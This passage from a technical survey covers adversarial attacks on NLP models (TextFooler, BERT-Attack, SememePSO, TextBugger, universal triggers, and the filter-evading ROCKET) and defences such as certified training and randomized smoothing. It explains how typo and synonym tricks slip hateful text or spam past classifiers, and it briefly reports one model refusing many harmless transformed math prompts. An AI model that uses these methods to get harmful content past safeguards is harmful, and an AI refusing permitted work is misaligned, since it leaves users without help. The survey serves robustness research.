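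The objection about ambiguity applies fairly strongly here. In one puzzle, "C is the father of F" becomes a statement that C is the only son of F's grandfather. C is F's father if this is the paternal grandfather, but F's uncle if it is the maternal one. The paper uses this pair as its opening example, even though two annotators checked that the versions were equivalent and rarely disagreed. Other rewrites also make the task harder. One replaces each number in a series with a 32-character code that nobody could decode by hand. The drops therefore don't reliably measure how well these models understand rephrased questions.

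Golikov and colleagues ran a stricter test using problems from the AIME, a difficult American school math competition. They applied 13 mechanical transformations to the text, such as reversing the word order, writing it in a zigzag, or alternating the words of two problems. Each prompt explained how to undo the change, and a program confirmed that the original could be recovered exactly. They tested eight models, with 8 or 16 attempts at each problem.

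GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts, which is a different failure from answering incorrectly. The five open-weight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did much worse. Their average accuracy fell by up to 54%, and on some transformations by up to 100%. Response length may explain part of the drop, because decoding the text uses tokens and answers longer than 32,000 tokens counted as wrong.

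A second experiment avoided that difficulty by leaving the text unchanged. Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt, allowed up to 128,000 tokens, and scored only the last problem. All the open-weight models they tested did worse on that problem than when it was given alone. The distracting text was largely the models' own work on the earlier problems, whether correct or incorrect.

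## Attacks that search for damaging words

Unlike attacks that add a distracting sentence, some attacks change words in the original text. A program tries many changes until it finds some that make the model err. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, split this process into two steps, first deciding which replacements to allow for each word and then searching the combinations for one that works. A high success rate can therefore come from a good search or from loose rules about which replacements are allowed.

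### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is a common baseline in later work. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker with grey-box access, who can see the model's scores. It has four steps:

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of word w is F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the model's score for Y. If the deletion alone changes the model's answer, the program also adds the rise in the new label's score. It then drops very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
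2. **List synonyms.** For the most important word, the program takes up to 50 words with similar *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent words. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way, and requires at least 0.7. In ordinary embeddings, opposites such as "better" and "worst" can be close together because they occur in similar contexts. TextFooler uses a set that earlier researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
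3. **Filter them.** The program discards words that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the new sentence with the old one. If the similarity is below a set threshold, it discards the word.
4. **Substitute.** The program runs the target model on each surviving version. If any of them change the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most, and returns to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

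Suppose a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a "positive" score of 0.96. (The scores in this example are invented.) Deleting "charming" lowers the score to 0.71, deleting "clever" lowers it to 0.80, and deleting "script" or "film" barely changes it. The program therefore starts with "charming". Its synonyms for "charming" include the noun "charm", which the part-of-speech filter removes, and three adjectives that pass both filters. None of the adjectives changes the label, so the program keeps the one that lowers the score most, "quaint", and moves on to "clever".

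| Word | Replacement | Score for "positive" | Similarity to the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | delightful | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| charming | lovely | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| charming | **quaint** | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| clever | ingenious | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| clever | smart | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| clever | **crafty** | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| clever | cunning | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Both "crafty" and "cunning" bring the score below 0.5. The program picks "crafty" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, producing "A quaint film with a crafty script". The attack changes two of the seven words and needs 15 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and seven for the replacements.

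Most readers would probably still call the new review positive, but with less confidence. The search makes this shift more likely because, among the words that pass the filters, it favors those that most lower the model's positive score, and some of them lower it because they are less positive. If the filters wrongly allow a word, the search is therefore likely to pick it.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. In the NLI rows, the attack changes the hypothesis.

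| Dataset and task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, sentiment of single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB, sentiment of whole reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG's News, topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
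| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI (matched) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Older models without BERT's pretraining did worse. On IMDB, for example, one of them fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

Most synonym swaps are harmless, so the attack relies heavily on its ranking step to find the few that aren't. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right on MR, 80.8% on AG's News and 59.2% on SNLI.

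Jin and colleagues also asked people to check 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. People gave the altered and original texts the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI, and rated the grammar of the altered texts only slightly lower. Some substitutions were bad, such as the one that turned "One man shows the ransom money" into "One man testify the ransom money". In NLI, replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the correct answer, because a premise about a kid does not entail a hypothesis about a girl.

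### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, judged the same attack, TextFooler, much more harshly. They showed people the original and altered texts together and asked them to rate the statement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the paper's pass mark of 4. An older synonym attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

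The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar, and people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT changed its answer from negative to positive, which is hard to call an error.

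An automatic grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural. People shown a mixture of original and altered film reviews could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. They kept TextFooler's search, added the grammar checker, and used human ratings to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, but the attack success rate (ASR) against BERT fell sharply.

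| Dataset | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks of this kind when the changes actually preserve meaning and grammar.

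That conclusion is reasonable for the attack they tested, but a threshold of 0.9 also rejects good synonyms, which leaves the search with few words to try. Some of the attacks that still succeed also reveal clear failures of the model. For instance, BERT correctly classified a review that began "Skip the film" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

The study also found that TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler allowed worse replacements, not because it searched better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. Under TextFooler's looser rules, it succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, but it needed about 40 times as many queries.

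### Typos, predicted words and a swarm

Three other attacks from the same period keep the idea of finding a model's weak points but get their replacements elsewhere.

| Attack | Where the replacements come from | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | four kinds of typo, plus nearby words in an embedding | ranks sentences, then words, and keeps the most damaging of five changes to each word |
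| BERT-Attack | words that a second BERT predicts for that position | ranks words, then replaces them one at a time |
| SememePSO | words with the same units of meaning in HowNet, a lexical database | improves a "swarm" of 60 altered texts together |

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) designed the attack in *TEXTBUGGER* to make changes that readers would overlook or easily correct. The program can alter "foolish" by inserting a space ("f oolish"), deleting a letter ("folish"), swapping two letters ("fooilsh"), using a lookalike character ("fo0lish") or substituting a similar word ("silly"). *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that keep a text's appearance nearly the same from those that keep its meaning nearly the same, and TextBugger uses both kinds. The typos work because many models of the time had a fixed dictionary of whole words and treated every misspelling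 as the same "unknown" word, so they lost the word "foolish" while a person could still read it.

Li, Ji and colleagues tested TextBugger on commercial services that returned confidence scores. On IMDB reviews it succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services and 70.1% of the time against Google's, changing between 1.2% and 5.7% of the words. People correctly labelled 94.9% of a sample of altered texts, compared with 95.5% of unaltered ones. A spelling checker reduced the success rates on these three services to between 20.8% and 32.2%, but it corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions. These results are for the 2018 versions of the services, which may have been replaced since.

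*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) finds replacement words using BERT's pretrained ability to predict missing words. It runs the text through a second copy of BERT that has had no fine-tuning, and uses the most likely words for each position as candidate replacements. It leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The predictions suit the context, so the attack does not need a separate check on part of speech. However, a word's opposite often suits the context too, so for sentiment tasks the program has to remove antonyms with a dictionary.

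This attack was more efficient than TextFooler. On IMDB it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% instead of 13.6%, changed 4.4% of the words instead of 6.1%, and needed 454 queries instead of 1,134. But when Li, Ma and colleagues had people label 100 original and 100 altered examples from MNLI, the labelers' accuracy fell from 90% on the originals to 70% on the altered ones. On IMDB it fell only from 91% to 85%. So at least on MNLI, some of the model's "errors" were on texts that people also found hard to label.

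SememePSO, by Zang and colleagues, finds replacement words using HowNet, whose editors labelled over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called *sememes*. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. This gives about 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with about three from a thesaurus or from embeddings with strict limits. For "pie", the thesaurus WordNet gives no candidates, while HowNet gives over 60, including "cake", "pizza" and "popcorn". These aren't synonyms, but using one in place of "pie" would hardly change how positive or negative a film review is.

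The search is a version of *particle swarm optimization*. It starts with a swarm of 60 copies of the text, each with one random substitution, and scores each copy by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The program records each copy's best version so far and the best version in the swarm. In each round, a copy may take some words from its own best version and then some from the swarm's best. Early rounds favour the copy's own best, which keeps the swarm varied, and later rounds favour the swarm's best. Occasional random substitutions help the search reach new combinations. The search stops when a copy fools the model, or after 20 rounds.

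Against BERT, SememePSO succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. A simpler one-word-at-a-time search using the same candidates succeeded on 80.5%, 74.8% and 66.3%, so the swarm search helped considerably. On SST-2, people gave 72.0% of the successful altered texts their original label, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences.

SememePSO fooled BERT without changing the correct label on roughly 66% of SST-2 sentences (91.2% × 72.0%), compared with 10.6% for TFAdjusted on MR, which also consists of single sentences from film reviews. The difference comes partly from SememePSO's search and larger supply of candidates, and partly from how each paper defined success. Zang and colleagues required only that the correct answer stay the same. Morris and colleagues required the meaning to stay the same, a stricter standard by which BERT looks fairly robust.

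Zang and colleagues also show how easily an attacker can inflate a success rate. When they loosened the limits of an embedding-based attack, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful examples whose correct label was unchanged fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The rate of valid successes, which is the product of the two, fell from about 49% to 47%, so all of the apparent improvement came from invalid examples.

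### Searching with gradients

All these attacks need at least one query for every change they test, but an attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of many changes at once. *HotFlip* (2017) did this for a classifier that reads text one character at a time, and found that changing a single character could make it err. *OutFlip* (2021) restates the method for whole words.

The method represents the word at position i as a very long list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The entry for the actual word is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing word a with word b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. The gradient tells the attacker how fast the loss L would rise if each entry increased slightly, so the estimated effect of the whole replacement is

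$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gradient is −0.4 for "charming" and +0.9 for "quaint" at the same position. Replacing "charming" with "quaint" would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.9 − (−0.4) = 1.3. A single gradient calculation gives the values for every word at every position, which covers about 600,000 possible replacements for a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000.

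This is a *first-order* estimate, meaning it treats the loss as a straight line. The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a word is a larger one, so the attacker still has to run the model on the most promising candidates. Several replacements may also work better together than their separate estimates suggest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes how HotFlip handles this with *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial solutions at each step instead of only the best one.

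The formula ignores meaning, so the word that most raises the loss on a positive review may be "terrible". OutFlip's version therefore requires the replacement to be similar to the original word and to have the same part of speech. Using gradients makes the search faster but does not help decide which replacements are fair.

### One string for many inputs

The attacks described so far run a new search for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for *universal triggers*, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input from a dataset. Finding a sequence that works across many examples is harder than fooling the model once, but anyone can then paste it into a new text without querying the model.

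On SNLI, a trigger reduced a model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. On SQuAD, another made a model answer 72% of "why" questions with the same violent phrase, whatever the passage was about. Wallace and colleagues needed white-box access to one model to find the triggers, but in every task they tested, the triggers also worked to some degree on other models.

A trigger that works on almost any input is also evidence about the model as a whole. Using SNLI triggers, Wallace and colleagues confirmed that models exploit biases in the dataset. This fits Gururangan and colleagues' finding that certain words in a hypothesis give away its label. If a model treats a word as a sign of contradiction, adding that word should shift its answer on thousands of pairs. Part of the resulting drop in accuracy may be legitimate, though, because an added word can also change what the hypothesis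 claims.

Triggers are usually criticized as gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect such ungrammatical strings. These rules offer limited protection, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced effective triggers that looked natural to people. Later researchers used the same general kind of search to attack the safety training of chat models.

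### Attackers who do not need to be subtle

Most of this work assumes that a good attack is one people would not notice. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that this assumption is wrong for security. Someone who posts an insult wants it to get past the filter and still be understood by readers, and doesn't care if it is full of odd spaces and symbols. The sender also sees only whether the filter accepted the message, cannot submit it thousands of times, and probably knows nothing about language models.

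TextFooler is badly suited to this attacker. It needs the filter's confidence scores and many queries, and its replacements can destroy the message. A synonym that makes an insult harder for the filter to detect may also make it less insulting.

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues collected ten datasets on five security tasks, including spam, toxic comments and fake reviews. They wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, based on real users' tricks. It adds innocent words to the beginning or end of the text, then inserts spaces or stray characters and deletes, swaps or replaces letters until the filter accepts the message or the attempts run out. They ran ROCKET and the older attacks against BERT, giving the attacks access only to BERT's decisions. People rated from 0 to 2 whether the altered texts kept their harmful meaning. The table gives results for hateful or offensive tweets, with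 a column for spam emails. DeepWordBug is an earlier attack that uses typos, shown here at the stronger of two settings.

| Attack | ASR, tweets | Average queries, tweets | Meaning kept, toxic texts (out of 2) | ASR, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 0.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 2.2% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 0.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 0.0% |
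| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 1.1% |

DeepWordBug got past the filter more often than ROCKET, but its messages often lost their meaning, while ROCKET's almost always kept theirs. BERT-Attack was the worst at preserving meaning, although it was designed to preserve both meaning and fluency.

Crude attacks did not always work. None of the five attacks had much success with this spam dataset, and BERT-Attack beat ROCKET on some of the other datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's poor results were due both to the missing scores and to the differences between these tasks and those in its original tests. They tested only BERT-base, so the figures are weak evidence about the filters that companies use now.

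Chen and colleagues' argument is compatible with the criticism from Morris and colleagues, because the two groups have different tests in mind. A test of whether a model understands language is unfair if the altered texts don't keep their meaning, whereas a test of a spam or hate-speech filter needs to show whether the harmful message gets through, however ugly it looks. Morris and colleagues themselves give the example of illegally shared PDFs, where readers know that someone has altered the file but don't mind. Chen and colleagues accept that fluency still helps senders of spam and fake news, since people are more likely to respond to a message that looks natural.

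## Training against attacks and proving resistance

The obvious defence against an attack is to add its examples to the training data. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on their distractors, it resisted that kind but not slightly different ones. In a word-substitution attack, a ten-word sentence with five permitted options for each word (the original and four substitutes) has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, versions, and each further word multiplies that number by five. Training can cover only a tiny sample of these versions, and an attack can try only a few of them.

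Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the first models that provably resist every combination in such a set. A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer, and the property it proves is called *certified robustness*. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, published the same month, used the same technique, interval bound propagation.

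### Which words may replace which

Jia and colleagues based their rules on GeneticAttack, the older synonym attack that Morris and colleagues compared with TextFooler. A word's candidate substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours within a set distance, in an embedding that keeps antonyms apart. A language model then rules out substitutes that make the surrounding text much less probable. GeneticAttack could replace the same word repeatedly and end up far from its original meaning, so Jia and colleagues allowed only one replacement per word, judged against the original sentence. Even under these rules, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions.

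Giving all synonyms the same embedding would prevent synonym swaps from changing a model's output, but it would also erase the differences between some words with opposite meanings. Synonyms form chains, and every word in a chain would have to share one embedding. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of their 50,000 words would fall into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

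Some of the permitted substitutions are poor. In the paper's examples, "worst" becomes "toughest" and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable". A model certified over this set must therefore give the same answer to some texts whose meaning has arguably changed.

### Bounding every version at once

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for each number inside the network. These limits hold for every permitted version of the text, and IBP finds them without listing the versions. If a word has three options, IBP starts by taking the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across their embeddings, which gives a box that contains all three. It then passes the box through the network one layer at a time.

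Suppose the word "great" may become "good" or "fine", and each word has two coordinates, v₁ and v₂. A layer computes h₁ = 2v₁ − v₂ and h₂ = v₁ + v₂, and the model's score is h₁ − 0.4h₂, where a score above zero means "positive". (All the numbers are invented.)

| Quantity | great | good | fine | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| v₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
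| h₁ = 2v₁ − v₂ | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| h₂ = v₁ + v₂ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Score = h₁ − 0.4h₂ | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.08 to 1.46 |

The lower limit of h₁ combines the smallest v₁ with the largest v₂, because v₂ has a negative weight: 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The lower limit of the score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.08. That is above zero, so no permitted substitution can make the answer negative. For a layer with weights w and bias b, and inputs between ℓ and u, the general rule is

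$$\text{centre} = w\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2}+b, \qquad \text{radius} = |w|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2}.$$

Common activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, never decrease as their input rises, so the program applies them to both limits. Jia and colleagues derived further rules for multiplication and for the softmax used in attention. A ten-word sentence then needs ten boxes and one pass through the network instead of 9.8 million.

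The limits are safe, but the interval is much wider than the range of true scores in the example, which is 0.56 to 1.16. Part of the gap arises because the box includes points that match no word, such as v₁ = 0.5 with v₂ = 0.4, and the rest because the method combines the worst h₁ with the worst h₂, even if no single word produces both. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. If the last weight were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the lower limit would be −0.05 and the certificate would fail, although all three words would still score at least 0.45.

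An ordinary network's intervals are usually far too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues trained for narrow ones:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big[(1-\kappa)\,L_\theta(x,y)+\kappa\,U_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the ordinary loss on text x with correct answer y, and U is the upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions of x. The weight κ sets how much the worst case counts (0.8 for the IMDB models). Training starts with boxes shrunk almost to a point and gradually expands them. The model also learns a transformation of the embeddings that makes each group of synonyms fit its box more closely. Without this transformation, certified accuracy on IMDB never rose above 52.2%.

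### What certified training gained and cost

The table gives percent accuracy for a convolutional network (which reads short windows of words) on IMDB and for a simpler model that sums word embeddings on SNLI. For data augmentation, Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered versions of each training example.

| Training | IMDB, under GeneticAttack's search | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under GeneticAttack's search | SNLI, certified |
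|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified training | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. On IMDB, it is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the certified model, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the model trained with augmentation. Augmentation did much better on SNLI, where the attacker can change only a short hypothesis, so random samples cover more of the possible changes.

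On unaltered text, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certified IMDB model reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it larger did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimization might help. Some of the loss may also come from having to treat "worst" and "toughest" alike. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

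The certified model's remaining errors were also less worrying, because it had usually been unsure of its original answer. It had been over 70% confident in that answer in only 14% of successful attacks, compared with 92% for the normally trained model. The normally trained model correctly classified a review beginning "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "found" was changed to "discovered".

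None of these models was a pretrained language model. They used fixed word embeddings and a few small layers.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

The usual alternative for larger models is *adversarial training*, which trains on inputs perturbed to raise the model's error but doesn't prove that the model resists attacks. Jia and colleagues rejected it because searching for word substitutions at every training step would be too slow. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) avoided this search by using gradients to make small numerical changes to the embeddings. The perturbed embeddings need not match any real words.

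The standard method, projected gradient descent, solves the minimax problem for adversarial robustness directly. For each batch of examples it takes several steps that increase the loss by changing the perturbation δ, then one step that reduces the loss by changing the parameters. This multiplies the cost of training, because each inner step needs a full pass forwards and backwards through the network. FreeLB gets more out of those passes:

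1. It adds a small random perturbation δ₀ to the embeddings X.
2. It runs the model and computes two gradients in the same pass, one for δ and one for the model's parameters θ.
3. It moves δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, scales it back if its size exceeds ε, and adds the parameter gradient to a running average.
4. After K repetitions of steps 2 and 3, it updates the parameters once, using the average.

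The standard method uses only the last perturbation to update the model. FreeLB learns from all K, as if each batch were K times larger, at almost no extra cost. Its approximate objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in I_t} L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y)\right],$$

where Z is the text, y is the correct answer, L is the loss, and I_t is the region that δ can reach in t steps without exceeding ε.

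Zhu, Cheng and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. In image recognition, adversarial training had lowered accuracy on clean images by as much as 10 to 15%. But in language, FreeLB raised BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The researchers argue that their adversary is strictly stronger than one limited to real words, because it can make changes that no word swap could. This is true only of swaps within the limit ε, and a synonym's embedding may lie well outside it.

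Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, also perturbed embeddings but changed what the model is penalized for. Their objective adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss 𝓛:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

For classification, ℓ_s is the symmetrized KL divergence, D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P), which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. FreeLB compares the perturbed output with the correct label, while SMART's penalty compares it with the model's own output on the original input. The penalty, weighted by λ, therefore discourages sudden changes in the output even where the model is wrong.

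SMART also discourages large changes to the model at each update. It adds a penalty of μ times the average difference, again measured by ℓ_s, between the new model's outputs and the previous model's. This is meant to preserve knowledge from pretraining when the task has few examples, and the gains were largest on small datasets. With BERT-base, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on the far larger MNLI. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁵, so the method smooths the model's output only very close to each training example. Such small changes do not directly train the model to handle swapped words. AdvGLUE later tested both FreeLB and SMART on altered text.

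### Certificates by majority vote

*Randomized smoothing* can certify large pretrained models because it needs only their outputs. It creates many randomly altered copies of the input, has the model label each one, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a limited change to the input can't alter the result.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, alter the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a pool of related words. Suppose an attacker swaps "film" for "movie". If the two words have 97% of their pools in common, random copies of the original and altered texts will mostly look alike. For a text with three replaceable words whose pools overlap by at least 97%, 95% and 98%, the vote share of any label can shift by at most

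$$q = 1-0.97\times0.95\times0.98\approx 0.097.$$

In the worst case, the winner loses 9.7 percentage points and the runner-up gains 9.7, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2q, or 19.4 points. A vote of 80% to 20% passes because its lead is 60 points.

Each pool contains up to K words, linked to the original word through chains of synonyms. If a whole chain fits in the pool, all its words have identical pools, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote. Larger pools therefore help certification, but they make the copies less like the original text. For a convolutional network on IMDB, pools of up to 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered text and 65.6% certified accuracy. With a limit of 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with a limit of 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%.

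With BERT, SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB, while an ordinary BERT scored 20.1% under TextFooler. These figures cover different substitutions, since SAFER's certificate applies only to its own synonym list and TextFooler's rules are looser. On a convolutional network with the same synonym list, Ye and colleagues got 79.7% with interval bounds and 81.2% with SAFER. SAFER's main advance was that it worked with BERT at all. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) criticizes the synonym pools for linking unrelated words, and reports that SAFER gained some robustness but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

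SAFER and interval bounds require the defender to know the attacker's synonym list. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement with RanMASK, which hides random words instead of replacing them. In one of their illustrations, the altered sentence is "I truly like this movie" and each copy shows three of its five words. The model classifies three copies as positive, one as negative and one as neutral, so the final answer is "positive".

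The guarantee depends on how often a copy shows a word that the attacker changed. If an attacker changes d words of an h-word text and each copy shows k words, that probability is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

Copies that hide all the changed words are identical for the original and altered texts, so the attack can change votes only on copies that show at least one changed word. Δ is the share of such copies. For a 40-word news item with 90% of its words hidden (k = 4) and five words changed, Δ is about 0.43. If the right label gets 95% of the votes on the original text, it keeps at least 52% after the attack, which is still a majority. If it starts with 90%, it might keep only 47%, so the certificate fails.

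RanMASK can pass this second case because it subtracts βΔ instead of Δ. The factor β is the share of correct votes among the copies of the original text that show at least one of the positions to be changed. The attacker can't take correct votes from the other copies in this group, because they were already wrong. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over random positions, found it close to the overall vote share, and used that share instead. Here that gives 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.43, or about 0.51. But an attacker chooses which positions to change, and β can be larger for those than for random ones. If "love" is the only positive word in a review, for example, the copies that show it will be right more often than average. Certificates that depend on this approximation are therefore weaker than a strict proof. The vote share itself is also an estimate from 5,000 copies, with 95% confidence.

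With 90% of words hidden, RoBERTa was 91.1% accurate on AG's News, and for over half the texts, RanMASK certified that changing any five words would not change the answer. Sentiment classification was harder because hiding a few words can remove all the evidence. On SST-2, certifying over half the sentences against two changed words required hiding 70% of the words, which lowered accuracy to 83.3%.

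### How the defences held up against attacks

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RoBERTa models protected by several defences. The table gives accuracy in percent on AG's News. The figures without an attack come from the TextFooler test.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 15.8 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.9 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 44.0 |
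| Damaging synonyms added to training | 93.3 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 49.7 |
| RanMASK, average of scores | 89.1 | 42.7 | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| RanMASK, majority vote | 91.2 | 55.1 | 41.1 | 57.5 |

FreeLB helped a little, but the model still misclassified most texts under all three attacks. RanMASK did better, especially with a majority vote. Part of that advantage comes from giving the attacks little to guide their search. They look for words that slightly lower the model's score, but a small loss of confidence often changes no votes, an effect Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking worked best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies rose, which suggests that much of its measured robustness came from hiding useful signals from the attack. In *Fooling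 the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News fell to 19.8% under another attack, MAYA.

A valid certificate does not have this weakness, because it covers every change within the stated set, however the attacker searches. A proof about synonyms, though, gives no protection against typos, added sentences or deleted words. The set can also be too broad. A certificate against any change to two words also covers changes that reverse the meaning of a short review, such as replacing "loved" with "hated". A model certified this way would keep its old answer when it should change it, much like the models that failed on "obstinate" examples.

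### Certification in deeper and larger models

Interval bound propagation (IBP) has not scaled well to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models. Each layer adds some excess width to the intervals and passes it on to the next. In the 2022 paper on causal intervention, IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the intervals grew exponentially with depth.

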